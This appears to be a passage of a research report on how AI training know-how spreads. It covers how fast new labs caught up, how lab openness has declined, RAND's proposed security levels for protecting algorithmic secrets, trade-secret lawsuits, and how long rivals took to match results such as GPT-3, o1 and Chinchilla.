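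Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* tells that story in detail and is one of several recent attempts to write the craft down. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released its OLMo 3 models in November 2025 with their data, code and saved copies from each stage of training. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, publishes its experiments as they happen, including the ones that fail. Its 32-billion-parameter model had repeated jumps in the loss, and anyone can read how the team tried several fixes before changing the architecture partway through the run. Ordinary papers tend to leave out failures like this, which a newcomer would have learned about from a visit.

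Teachers have started to use this material. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) ran a course for supercomputer users who might be new to training language models, with lessons from runs on its own machines. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* use the code behind OPT-175B to show students how to test a training program before a long run. *Resources* (2024) lists public logs like Meta's and recommends them as one of the best ways to learn about unstable training. But few developers publish such logs, and the recent manuals mostly cover models far smaller than frontier models. OLMo 3's largest model has 32 billion parameters, and the one in Hugging Face's guide has 3 billion.

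Reading also can't replace practice on large training runs, which few people can get. A full-size run is a bit like a nuclear test, in that it is rare and expensive and shows designers whether their calculations were right. According to MacKenzie, when the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, designers came to trust their computer models more, especially as some older colleagues left. After testing resumed, they found they had badly underestimated how much ageing affected the weapons. Researchers who can only train small models might likewise put too much trust in their scaling laws.

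MacKenzie and Spinardi's main worry is that a skill dies out when nobody practises it. This applies much less to AI at present, because the labs train new models all the time. A long pause in large training runs might change that, but the code, data and logs would still preserve more of the skill than drawings of a bomb could.

### How long new teams have taken

If the unwritten part of the skill took many years to learn, even well-funded new teams should struggle for years. The table shows how several teams founded since 2023 have performed.

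| Team | Start | Experienced people | Compute or funding | First model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Founders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere | About 100,000 chips by late 2024 | Grok 3, February 2025 (23 months) |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Few, if any, from American frontier labs | 2,048 chips for V3's final run | V3, December 2024 (17 months) |
| Meta's new lab | June 2025 | Many from rival labs, plus Meta's own staff | Among the largest in the world | Muse Spark, April 2026 (10 months) |
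| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Many from OpenAI, including its former technology chief | $2 billion raised by July 2025 | None by the end of 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Led by OpenAI's former chief scientist | About $3 billion raised by April 2025 | None by the end of 2025 |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had both experienced people and enormous amounts of compute, so it can only show that the two together are enough to catch up in about two years. Its early history gives a hint about which mattered more. The founders released their first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, and it was well behind the best models of the time. They came close to the frontier only after building one of the world's largest clusters. This fits the view that compute was holding them back, but by then they had also had another year of practice.

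At least half of xAI's founding team had left by the spring of 2026. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that Grok 4.6, from xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a widely used index and just below Anthropic's Fable 5 Max. The company should have fallen behind if mainly the people who left had the skill, so others there must have learned the work, or it hired people who already knew it.

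DeepSeek is the hardest case to reconcile with Collins's finding that people need contact with a group that has already succeeded. Its team, mostly trained in China, reported that while training V3 it never had to return to an earlier copy of the model and always recovered from jumps in the loss. That is a much smoother run than Meta's engineers had with OPT-175B three years earlier.

DeepSeek had existing knowledge to build on, though. Its researchers could read American papers, examine open-weight models such as Llama, and learn from people at other Chinese companies and universities. Its parent company, a hedge fund, had built a cluster of about 10,000 chips before DeepSeek existed, so some of its engineers had been practising for longer than 17 months. So the case doesn't show that a team could manage without the work that the leading labs and others had published.

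Meta is the most informative case, because it had compute and years of practice and still did badly. Its researchers had trained OPT-175B and three generations of Llama models before they released Llama 4 in April 2025. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, describes Llama 4's poor reception and Meta's response. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from rival labs with very large pay offers. The new team spent about nine months rebuilding Meta's training methods and software, and released Muse Spark in April 2026.

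The new model was much better. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This test was run outside Meta, which matters because Meta had used special unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its published scores, as Kahn notes.

The new people don't deserve all the credit, because Meta was also putting a lot of money into compute at the same time. One of Meta's own figures helps a little to separate the two effects. The company said that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, which is an improvement in know-how rather than in the number of chips. But methods were improving everywhere. Epoch AI estimates a sixfold improvement a year, and at that rate an average developer would have made most of Meta's gain over the same twelve months. Meta's methods improved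 perhaps 1.7 times as much as the average developer's, or somewhat more, which is a useful gain and about what one might expect from a company catching up after a bad year.

We also can't tell whether the recruits brought tacit skill or secrets. A researcher from OpenAI might have learned through practice how to rescue a failing training run, or might just remember a setting that OpenAI had never published. Hiring transfers both, but a leaked document would transfer only the secrets.

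Ten months also overstates how quickly Meta caught up. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had already announced a stronger model, Mythos, when Muse Spark came out. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gave Meta's updated model 51 points, against 60 for the leader, Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) noted that it still trailed the best Anthropic and OpenAI models on a measure of coding. OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* reports that the August version scored 54, against 61 for Claude Opus 5. In September, according to SiliconANGLE, version 1.3 was behind only two Anthropic models. So Meta needed about ten months to produce a competitive model and about fifteen to get close to the top. In October it released a larger model, trained at its gigawatt-scale Prometheus data centre, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

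Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence are the closest examples of what experienced people can do with less compute. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Neither company had released a frontier model by the end of 2025, though both should have produced one quickly if experienced people were the only scarce ingredient. Both had raised a lot of money for start-ups, but Anthropic spent nearly three times as much on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 as Safe Superintelligence had raised in total by April 2025.

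This is weaker evidence for the importance of compute than it looks, because neither company was simply trying to release a frontier model as soon as possible. Thinking Machines' first product, released in October 2025, was a service that helps customers adjust other developers' open-weight models. Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so outsiders can't judge its progress from its releases. Sutskever also argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the gap in research compute was smaller than the funding suggests, since larger labs use much of their compute to serve customers. Still, both companies lost co-founders to Meta in 2025, as we would expect if skilled people want to work where the compute is.

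The teams that caught up are also easier to notice than those that didn't. Money alone evidently doesn't produce the skill on a fixed schedule. Apple has had the money to build a frontier lab for years, but in January 2026 it agreed to base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini.

Even so, three quite different teams with enough compute took between ten months and two years to get close to the frontier. Learning the unwritten part of the skill therefore delays teams like these by one or two years at most, and some of that time went on building data centres and software. But they all learned while others were still publishing papers and releasing open-weight models, and xAI and Meta could also hire from the leading labs. A new team would probably take longer if the labs cut off both sources of knowledge, but these cases don't show how much longer.

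## What do AI companies publish, and how well do they keep the rest secret?

The leading labs now publish much less than they used to, but they have found it harder to stop departing employees from taking knowledge with them.

### From open papers to closed reports

Nearly all of today's large language models build on the Transformer, an architecture that eight researchers at Google described in a 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central step is a formula for deciding how much each part of a text matters to every other part:

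$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*. The model compares each token's query with the other tokens' keys to produce scores, and divides these by the square root of the keys' length, *d<sub>k</sub>*, to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the result for each token is a weighted average of the values.

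Google's researchers released code along with the paper, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on the architecture about a year later. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on how little AI companies publish, the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla calls Google's paper a classic cautionary tale. Abdalla points out that Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google for it.

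OpenAI began to hold things back in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November. The method was public throughout, because OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-2's design with the announcement. In 2020, after a delay, it also published the main settings of GPT-3, which Meta's engineers later relied on for OPT-175B.

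The GPT-4 report of March 2023 ran to about 100 pages but left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past. Other developers could still pay to use the model and see what was possible.

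In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, too, had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The report cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher there as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The papers that DeepMind never releases probably matter more than the embargoed ones, which reach readers at most six months late, but outsiders can't count how many it withholds.

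Chinese labs went on publishing in detail. DeepSeek's reports on V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) described the models' architecture and how the company had trained R1 to reason with reinforcement learning. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning for its own reasoning model, o1, but had said little about how. Even DeepSeek's reports left out much of the earlier research and experiments, which would have shown newcomers which ideas had failed. The company put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million and noted that this excluded that earlier work. Analysts have estimated DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

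In 2026 three of the most important suppliers of open-weight models kept some of their new models closed. Meta did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, and Alibaba and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, also released models that customers could use only through the companies' own services. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer, and that on 1 September the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open. Even so, none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined included the full data recipe, which is a large part of the know-how.

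### How much openness has declined

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on whether they disclose information such as their data sources, training compute and rules for customers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

Some of the fall since 2024 comes from changes to the survey. The researchers changed many of the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes the new criteria when it gives the two averages. Companies also made less effort. In 2024 they all submitted reports on their own practices, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Mistral,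 a French developer whose score fell by 37 points, was one of the six that didn't.

Still, some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Scores also fell at Meta (by 29 points), OpenAI (14), Google (6), Anthropic (5) and Amazon (2).

The Index is only a rough guide to how much know-how reaches rivals. Just 34 of its indicators concern data, compute and the other resources that go into building a model. A company can lose points for saying little about how people use its products, though that information would hardly help anyone build a competing product. DeepSeek's papers taught other developers a great deal, yet DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, perhaps because it has no lead at the frontier to protect. More relevantly, training data and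 training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The availability of training code is a better guide to whether outsiders could repeat a recipe. Of the 95 notable models for 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, 80 were released without training code and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size.

Scientific papers are another possible measure of openness. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues searched for papers by all 317 AI companies that had been private and worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half of these companies had never led a paper, 许 reports, and only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more. The study understates how much AI companies publish, since it left out blog posts and technical reports, where many of them now announce their work.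 It also wouldn't cover Google or Meta, whose shares trade publicly. The computer scientist Nur Ahmed says in the same report that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, but an AI company usually gains little by revealing a technical advance.

### Why ideas are hard to guard

A method can leak even if the company never publishes it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examines what it would take to prevent this. It draws on earlier work and on consultations with 20 experts in AI and security, half of whom met at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025.

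A company can keep a model's parameters on a small number of guarded servers. An insight is harder to confine, because it may exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories all at once. RAND's team describes insights by six properties:

- Size: how much information somebody would need to copy.
- Access: how many people in the company need to know it to do their jobs.
- Medium: where it exists, such as in code, in slides or only in somebody's head.
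- Observability: whether outsiders can work it out from the product.
- Transferability: how easily it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks.
- Shelf life: how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or somebody else finds it.

A complete training system might run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise, while a trick for adjusting a model might take two sentences to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

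This seems to contradict Collins's study of lasers, in which nobody managed to build one from a written description alone. The difference is probably who receives the information. A team that already trains large models has most of the skill it needs, and may be missing only an idea, or the news that an idea works. A beginner would get much less from the same conversation. RAND's team makes a similar point about stolen training recipes, which are of little direct use to anyone without the compute, data and engineers to carry them out.

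Shelf life limits what any single secret is worth. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every *d* months, and that a lab has a secret method that saves a fraction *s* of its compute. The secret is then worth this many months of ordinary progress:

$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)$$

RAND's team cites an estimate that the compute requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a secret that cuts compute by 30% gives a lead of about four months. Epoch AI more recently estimated a sixfold improvement each year, which means halving every 4.6 months. At that rate, the lead shrinks to about two and a half months. A one-year lead would take three to five such secrets, if their savings multiply. Larger insights give longer leads, and some are useful for many generations of models.

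### What strong protection would cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security by the attackers that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic computer security |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encryption, staff training, sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Organised criminals, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Formal secrecy labels, separate networks, monitoring for insider threats |
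| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations | Isolated rooms and networks, limits on travel, remote work and publication |
| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Complete network isolation, security clearances, no remote work |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and RAND's team thinks many frontier labs may already have these measures. Staff would start to notice the restrictions at level 3.

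Level 4 would change daily life at a lab. The company would impose strict rules on foreign travel, require staff to report certain relationships, and review what they publish or post on social media. People could work remotely only from fixed, approved places. Secure areas would have no wireless internet or outside devices, and opening the most sensitive material would take at least two people. Researchers couldn't use AI coding assistants that run on somebody else's servers. A frontier lab could presumably run its own assistant inside the secure area, but a smaller developer would lose a tool that its competitors use all the time.

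At level 5, staff could discuss or work on the most protected insights only at approved secure sites. They would need government clearance or an equivalent, and some might have to live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive projects. This would be especially hard for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. For example, the right data mix may depend on the architecture. Preparing suitable buildings and clearing enough people could take years and might require government help.

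If such rules slowed a lab's research by 20%, which is only an assumption, the lab would lose 2.4 months of progress a year. That is roughly what it would gain from a secret that saves 30% of compute, at Epoch AI's pace. The rules would therefore make up for that loss only if they prevented the leak of at least one secret of that size each year. If the leading lab adopted them, its own lost productivity might slow the frontier more than its rivals' ignorance did.

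Some of the experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for expensive physical measures like soundproofed rooms, while most of those with a background in intelligence thought them essential against a hostile state. But the experts generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be very expensive. Nobody tested the security levels on a working lab, so they reflect informed opinion. Even at level 5, the study says only that a company could "plausibly" claim to stop a hostile state.

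### What contracts and courts can do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, where labs have little power to stop a researcher from moving straight to a rival. State law has voided most non-compete agreements since the nineteenth century. Labs can still enforce confidentiality agreements and sue over stolen trade secrets.

Trade-secret law gives AI companies only limited protection. US federal law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. But a rival may lawfully use the same method if its researchers discover it independently or work it out by studying a product they obtained lawfully. Employees may also take their general skills to a new job, and it can be hard to distinguish those skills from secrets. For example, a researcher who has learned which small experiments to trust will still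 know this after changing employers.

British employers have more control. Courts can enforce a non-compete agreement if its terms are reasonable, and a company can give staff a long notice period and pay them to stay at home during it. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain couldn't join a competitor for up to a year. Most technical secrets lose much of their value within a year. A researcher's skill in running experiments lasts much better, so the main effect of such a delay is that the new employer goes without the person's work for a year.

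Confidentiality rules can also hide things that have little to do with competition. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff about legally binding limits on what they may say. Anthropic and OpenAI also sought considerable control over what independent evaluators could publish about their models because they worried about trade secrets, according to a Reuters investigation described by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. RAND's team includes whistleblower protection among its level 2 measures, so it apparently doesn't see good security as a reason to silence staff who report wrongdoing.

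The best-known criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While working for Google, he founded an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

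Police arrested Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. On 20 August a federal judge threw out part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge upheld the theft conviction but acquitted Ding of espionage, because the evidence didn't prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, including his company and an investment firm. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

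The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet the uploads went on for almost a year and Ding stayed at Google for months afterwards. A more careful thief could presumably have done better. The files' value to a competitor is less clear, since Ding's promises to investors were part of a sales pitch. The courts also moved slowly compared with the technology. The verdict came 22 months after the arrest. At the pace Epoch AI estimates, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of more than 25 in that time, so a training method that was new at the arrest would be badly out of date by the verdict.

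Companies have an even harder time when they sue a rival for hiring their staff. xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets through former xAI employees, including Xuechen Li, an engineer xAI had sued separately in 2025. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI on 15 June 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take any secrets. xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that Lin didn't allow another attempt. The company had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

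To win a case like this, a company needs evidence of what happened inside its rival, which it usually can't see. Copied files leave traces that a court can examine, but a new recruit who remembers that an experiment failed and quietly steers colleagues away from it leaves almost none. The law probably deters people from taking documents much more than from using what they know.

### How much is really secret?

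Secrecy can't achieve much if the labs have few important secrets. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated how much outsiders miss. He imagined choosing between a job at a frontier lab, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball showing what he would otherwise learn *n* months later. He guessed that the two would be equally useful if *n* were about two and a half. AI company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

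Shlegeris thinks the most useful inside information concerns how labs train models to behave safely and how they handle problems. He ranks early knowledge of what models can do second. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Shlegeris counts about ten months of secrecy before the release of o1. Competition has since pushed labs to release models sooner, though he expects the delay to grow again if one lab pulls far ahead. He ranks knowledge of new algorithms and architectures last. In his view the labs have little "secret sauce", since open-weight models aren't far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data.

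One reader disagreed in a comment on the same page. The commenter had the impression that labs had kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and that much more knowledge flowed between labs than from labs to open-source developers. But the commenter couldn't reconcile this with the strength of open models, and suggested that their developers may have gained a lot by training on the outputs of closed models, that open models may be worse than they look, or that the secrets may not matter very much.

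Another commenter thought that open models were further behind than test scores suggest, because their developers concentrate on coding and similar tasks and have less reason to keep test questions out of the training data. The commenter still agreed with Shlegeris that the labs have few important secrets, and attributed most of the labs' lead to compute.

Shlegeris and the first commenter are partly measuring different things. Shlegeris's figure of two and a half months is the value of inside information to a well-connected safety researcher who wants AI to go well and already hears a lot of gossip. A better data mix might be worth almost nothing to such a researcher and hundreds of millions of dollars to a competitor, so the figure isn't an estimate of how far a rival would fall behind without a lab's secrets. Shlegeris's low ranking of algorithms also partly reflects his purpose, because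 he doubts that most technical secrets would change anyone's understanding of the risks. The commenter discussed how many secrets exist and who knows them, but not what they are worth. A safety researcher could easily learn very little from hundreds of well-kept secrets that would save a competitor a lot of money.

Shlegeris's examples also suggest that labs sometimes guard things their rivals already know, and that a lab may not know which of its secrets are worth protecting. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data, before Google DeepMind published them in 2022. By contrast, Shlegeris has heard that while OpenAI was keeping quiet about its work on reasoning models, it wrongly assumed that other labs knew about the method too.

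If the first commenter is right that knowledge moves fairly freely between the leading labs, keeping it from the public does little to slow those labs down. Secrecy would mainly hold back universities, smaller companies and anyone else without friends or former colleagues at those labs. The commenter's claim is only one person's impression, but it fits with how easily researchers in California can change jobs.

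## How long does it take others to match a new result?

A lab that makes a discovery keeps its lead until rivals learn of it or make it themselves. Several cases show how long that has taken, but in most of them it is hard to separate the time before rivals knew the result was possible from the time they then needed to match it.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

Ben Cottier wrote the most detailed account of how one language model spread, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, based on research done in 2022. He examined GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, and eight similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the announcement. Deliberately replicating GPT-3 took much longer. Meta was the first to publish a successful replication, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the announcement.

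Cottier found that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build something like GPT-3, but hadn't appreciated how useful such a model would be or how predictably a larger one would improve. DeepMind was already beginning to recognize this when GPT-3 appeared. Google was paying less attention and took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with its PaLM model. So the most valuable thing the strongest labs learned from OpenAI was that the approach worked.

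Cottier estimates that Meta's OPT-175B project took only about 78 days, so the 23-month gap is a poor measure of how hard the work was. The job had also become much cheaper by the time Meta began. He estimates that the compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, cost $49 million, while the compute for OPT-175B cost $6 million. Newer chips account for much of the difference, and free software for spreading a large model over many chips had made the work easier. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also set out to replicate GPT-3 but got no further than a model with 20 billion parameters.

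Cottier concluded that compute was the main barrier to building such models and expertise the second. He also estimated how far money could replace expertise. His model of the compute budget *B* amounts to

$$B = P\,\frac{K D}{U}$$

*P* is what GPT-3's training calculations would have cost in 2022 at the list price for rented chips running constantly at full speed, about $0.8 million. *U* is the fraction of that speed a team achieves. *K* is the project's total compute divided by the compute for the final run, so it rises with every failed attempt. *D* is the share of the list price the team pays, which is lowest for labs with their own chips.

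To replicate GPT-3, a top lab might run its chips at half of full speed, use as much compute on experiments as on the final run, and pay 30% of the list price, which would cost about $1 million. A less practised team might reach 30% of full speed, use five times the compute of the final run, and pay 63% of the list price, which would cost about $8.6 million. Overall, Cottier estimated that a team with $10 million for compute needed only about four people, with two years' full-time experience between them of training models with at least a billion parameters. A team with $2 million would have needed skill and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had.

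Both figures are rough. The 90% interval for the larger budget runs from $3 million to $30 million, and Cottier admits that the speed a team achieves doesn't rise as neatly with experience as his model assumes. But if he is roughly right, a few million dollars could make up for most of the rare skill needed to repeat a published recipe. That option is much less practical at today's frontier, because a wealthy company could easily pay nine times an efficient price of $1 million, but hardly any could pay nine times $1 billion.

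Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had never published, another developer would have taken about six months to either build a model as capable as GPT-3 or discover the scaling laws behind it. This estimate is a judgement, with a very wide 90% interval of one to 18 months. Labs were already delaying publication by similar amounts. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to powerful models. He thinks both delays slowed the spread of these models significantly, but he didn't calculate by how much.

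### Reasoning models

OpenAI kept its work on reasoning models largely to itself for at least ten months. The work was under way by November 2023, when Reuters reported that a project called Q* could solve some school-level mathematics problems. OpenAI released a preview of the resulting model, o1, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and more computation when answering, but it hid the model's intermediate reasoning from users.

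Rivals then caught up quickly. DeepSeek offered a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's, and Alibaba and Google released early reasoning models before the end of the year. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's preview, DeepSeek released the finished R1, with its weights and a paper on the method.

It is tempting to conclude that rivals needed only four months once they knew that the idea worked. But DeepSeek had a head start. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1. The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a score *r*. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of its group:

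$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An answer that scores above its group's average gets a positive *A*, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like it. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard questions on a similar scale.

DeepSeek was therefore already working in this direction and might have developed R1 without o1. OpenAI's announcement probably still helped, because it showed that investing much more in reinforcement learning would be worthwhile. Several rivals released reasoning models within a few months of o1, and none had done so before it. That timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit if they had all been developing similar models already and were about to release them anyway.

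The method was easy to repeat once DeepSeek had described it. In DeepSeek's experiment, reinforcement learning without prior demonstrations raised a model's score on a hard school mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%. Within days of the paper, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model and about $30 of compute, though their model was not a rival to R1.

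Competitors took longer to match GPT-4, about a year from its release in March 2023. By Epoch AI's count, the first open-weight model to catch up was DeepSeek's V2, after about 14 months. OpenAI had withheld nearly everything about how it built GPT-4, which may explain part of the delay, but the scale of the training may also explain part of it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. A rival to GPT-4 had to gather many chips and complete a very large pretraining run, while DeepSeek could build R1 on V3, a model it had already trained.

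The o1 case also shows that a company can't easily sell a product while hiding that such a product can be built. OpenAI could have kept rivals unsure for longer by keeping o1 in-house, but it would have given up the revenue.

### AlphaFold 2 and the Chinchilla scaling laws

Scientists outside the large AI companies have also caught up within months. At the end of November 2020, the organisers of a contest to predict the shapes of proteins announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had far outperformed every other entry. DeepMind outlined its method in a short conference talk but did not yet publish a full description. David Baker's lab at the University of Washington used that outline and its own ideas to build RoseTTAFold. The lab posted its results in June 2021, about seven months after the contest, and published them in July on the same day as DeepMind's full paper.

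RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy without equalling it. Baker's group also had decades of experience with proteins, so a newcomer would probably have taken much longer. Even with the full paper, matching AlphaFold 2 took until 2022, when a group led from Columbia University released a trained model of equal accuracy. DeepMind had released the code for running its model but not for training it.

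DeepMind may have had less of a lead with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which it published in March 2022. Its researchers fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data.

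Most developers had been making their models too large. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of about 2.00. Cottier calculated that a model with only 15 billion parameters could reach the same loss with a third of the compute if it trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. The estimate cited by RAND's team suggests that the compute needed for a given result was halving every eight months. At that rate, a threefold reduction would take about a year of ordinary progress.

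This was a valuable secret, but if Shlegeris is right that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it, DeepMind couldn't have kept it from its closest competitors by staying silent. Those researchers may have worked it out independently or heard it from somebody at DeepMind. Outsiders didn't know it. Meta's engineers had just finished training OPT-175B on 180 billion tokens, far too few for a model of that size according to the formula. That same month, the BLOOM team began training a model that was also too large for its data.

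Publication therefore helped these outsiders most. Cottier thought the lower cost would let about 100 more groups build something like GPT-3 within two years if money were the only obstacle. After allowing for the shortage of skilled people, he cut that to 20. The reduction was an intuitive guess, but it shows how much he thought expertise still mattered after a method became public and cheap.

### How far behind followers are now

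Most of the recent figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. To measure the lag in months, researchers give each model a score based on many tests, take the best open model, and find when the best closed model was at the same level. The result depends heavily on how they choose that earlier date. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 from January until June, when a better one replaces it, and an open model scoring 150 comes out in July. The lag is six months if they count from the day a closed model first reached 150, but one month if they count from the day the better closed model came out.

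In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) counts from the first day, while Epoch AI counts from the last day and treats an open model as having caught up if the closed model isn't significantly better. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, its average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six.

The US and British governments run their own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The table also includes two more specialised results from *Open-weight models*, a page of Epoch AI's research on the subject.

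| Measured by | Models compared with the best closed or US models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since 2023 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, models up to December 2025 | Best Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five technical fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models in 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
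| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly, from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
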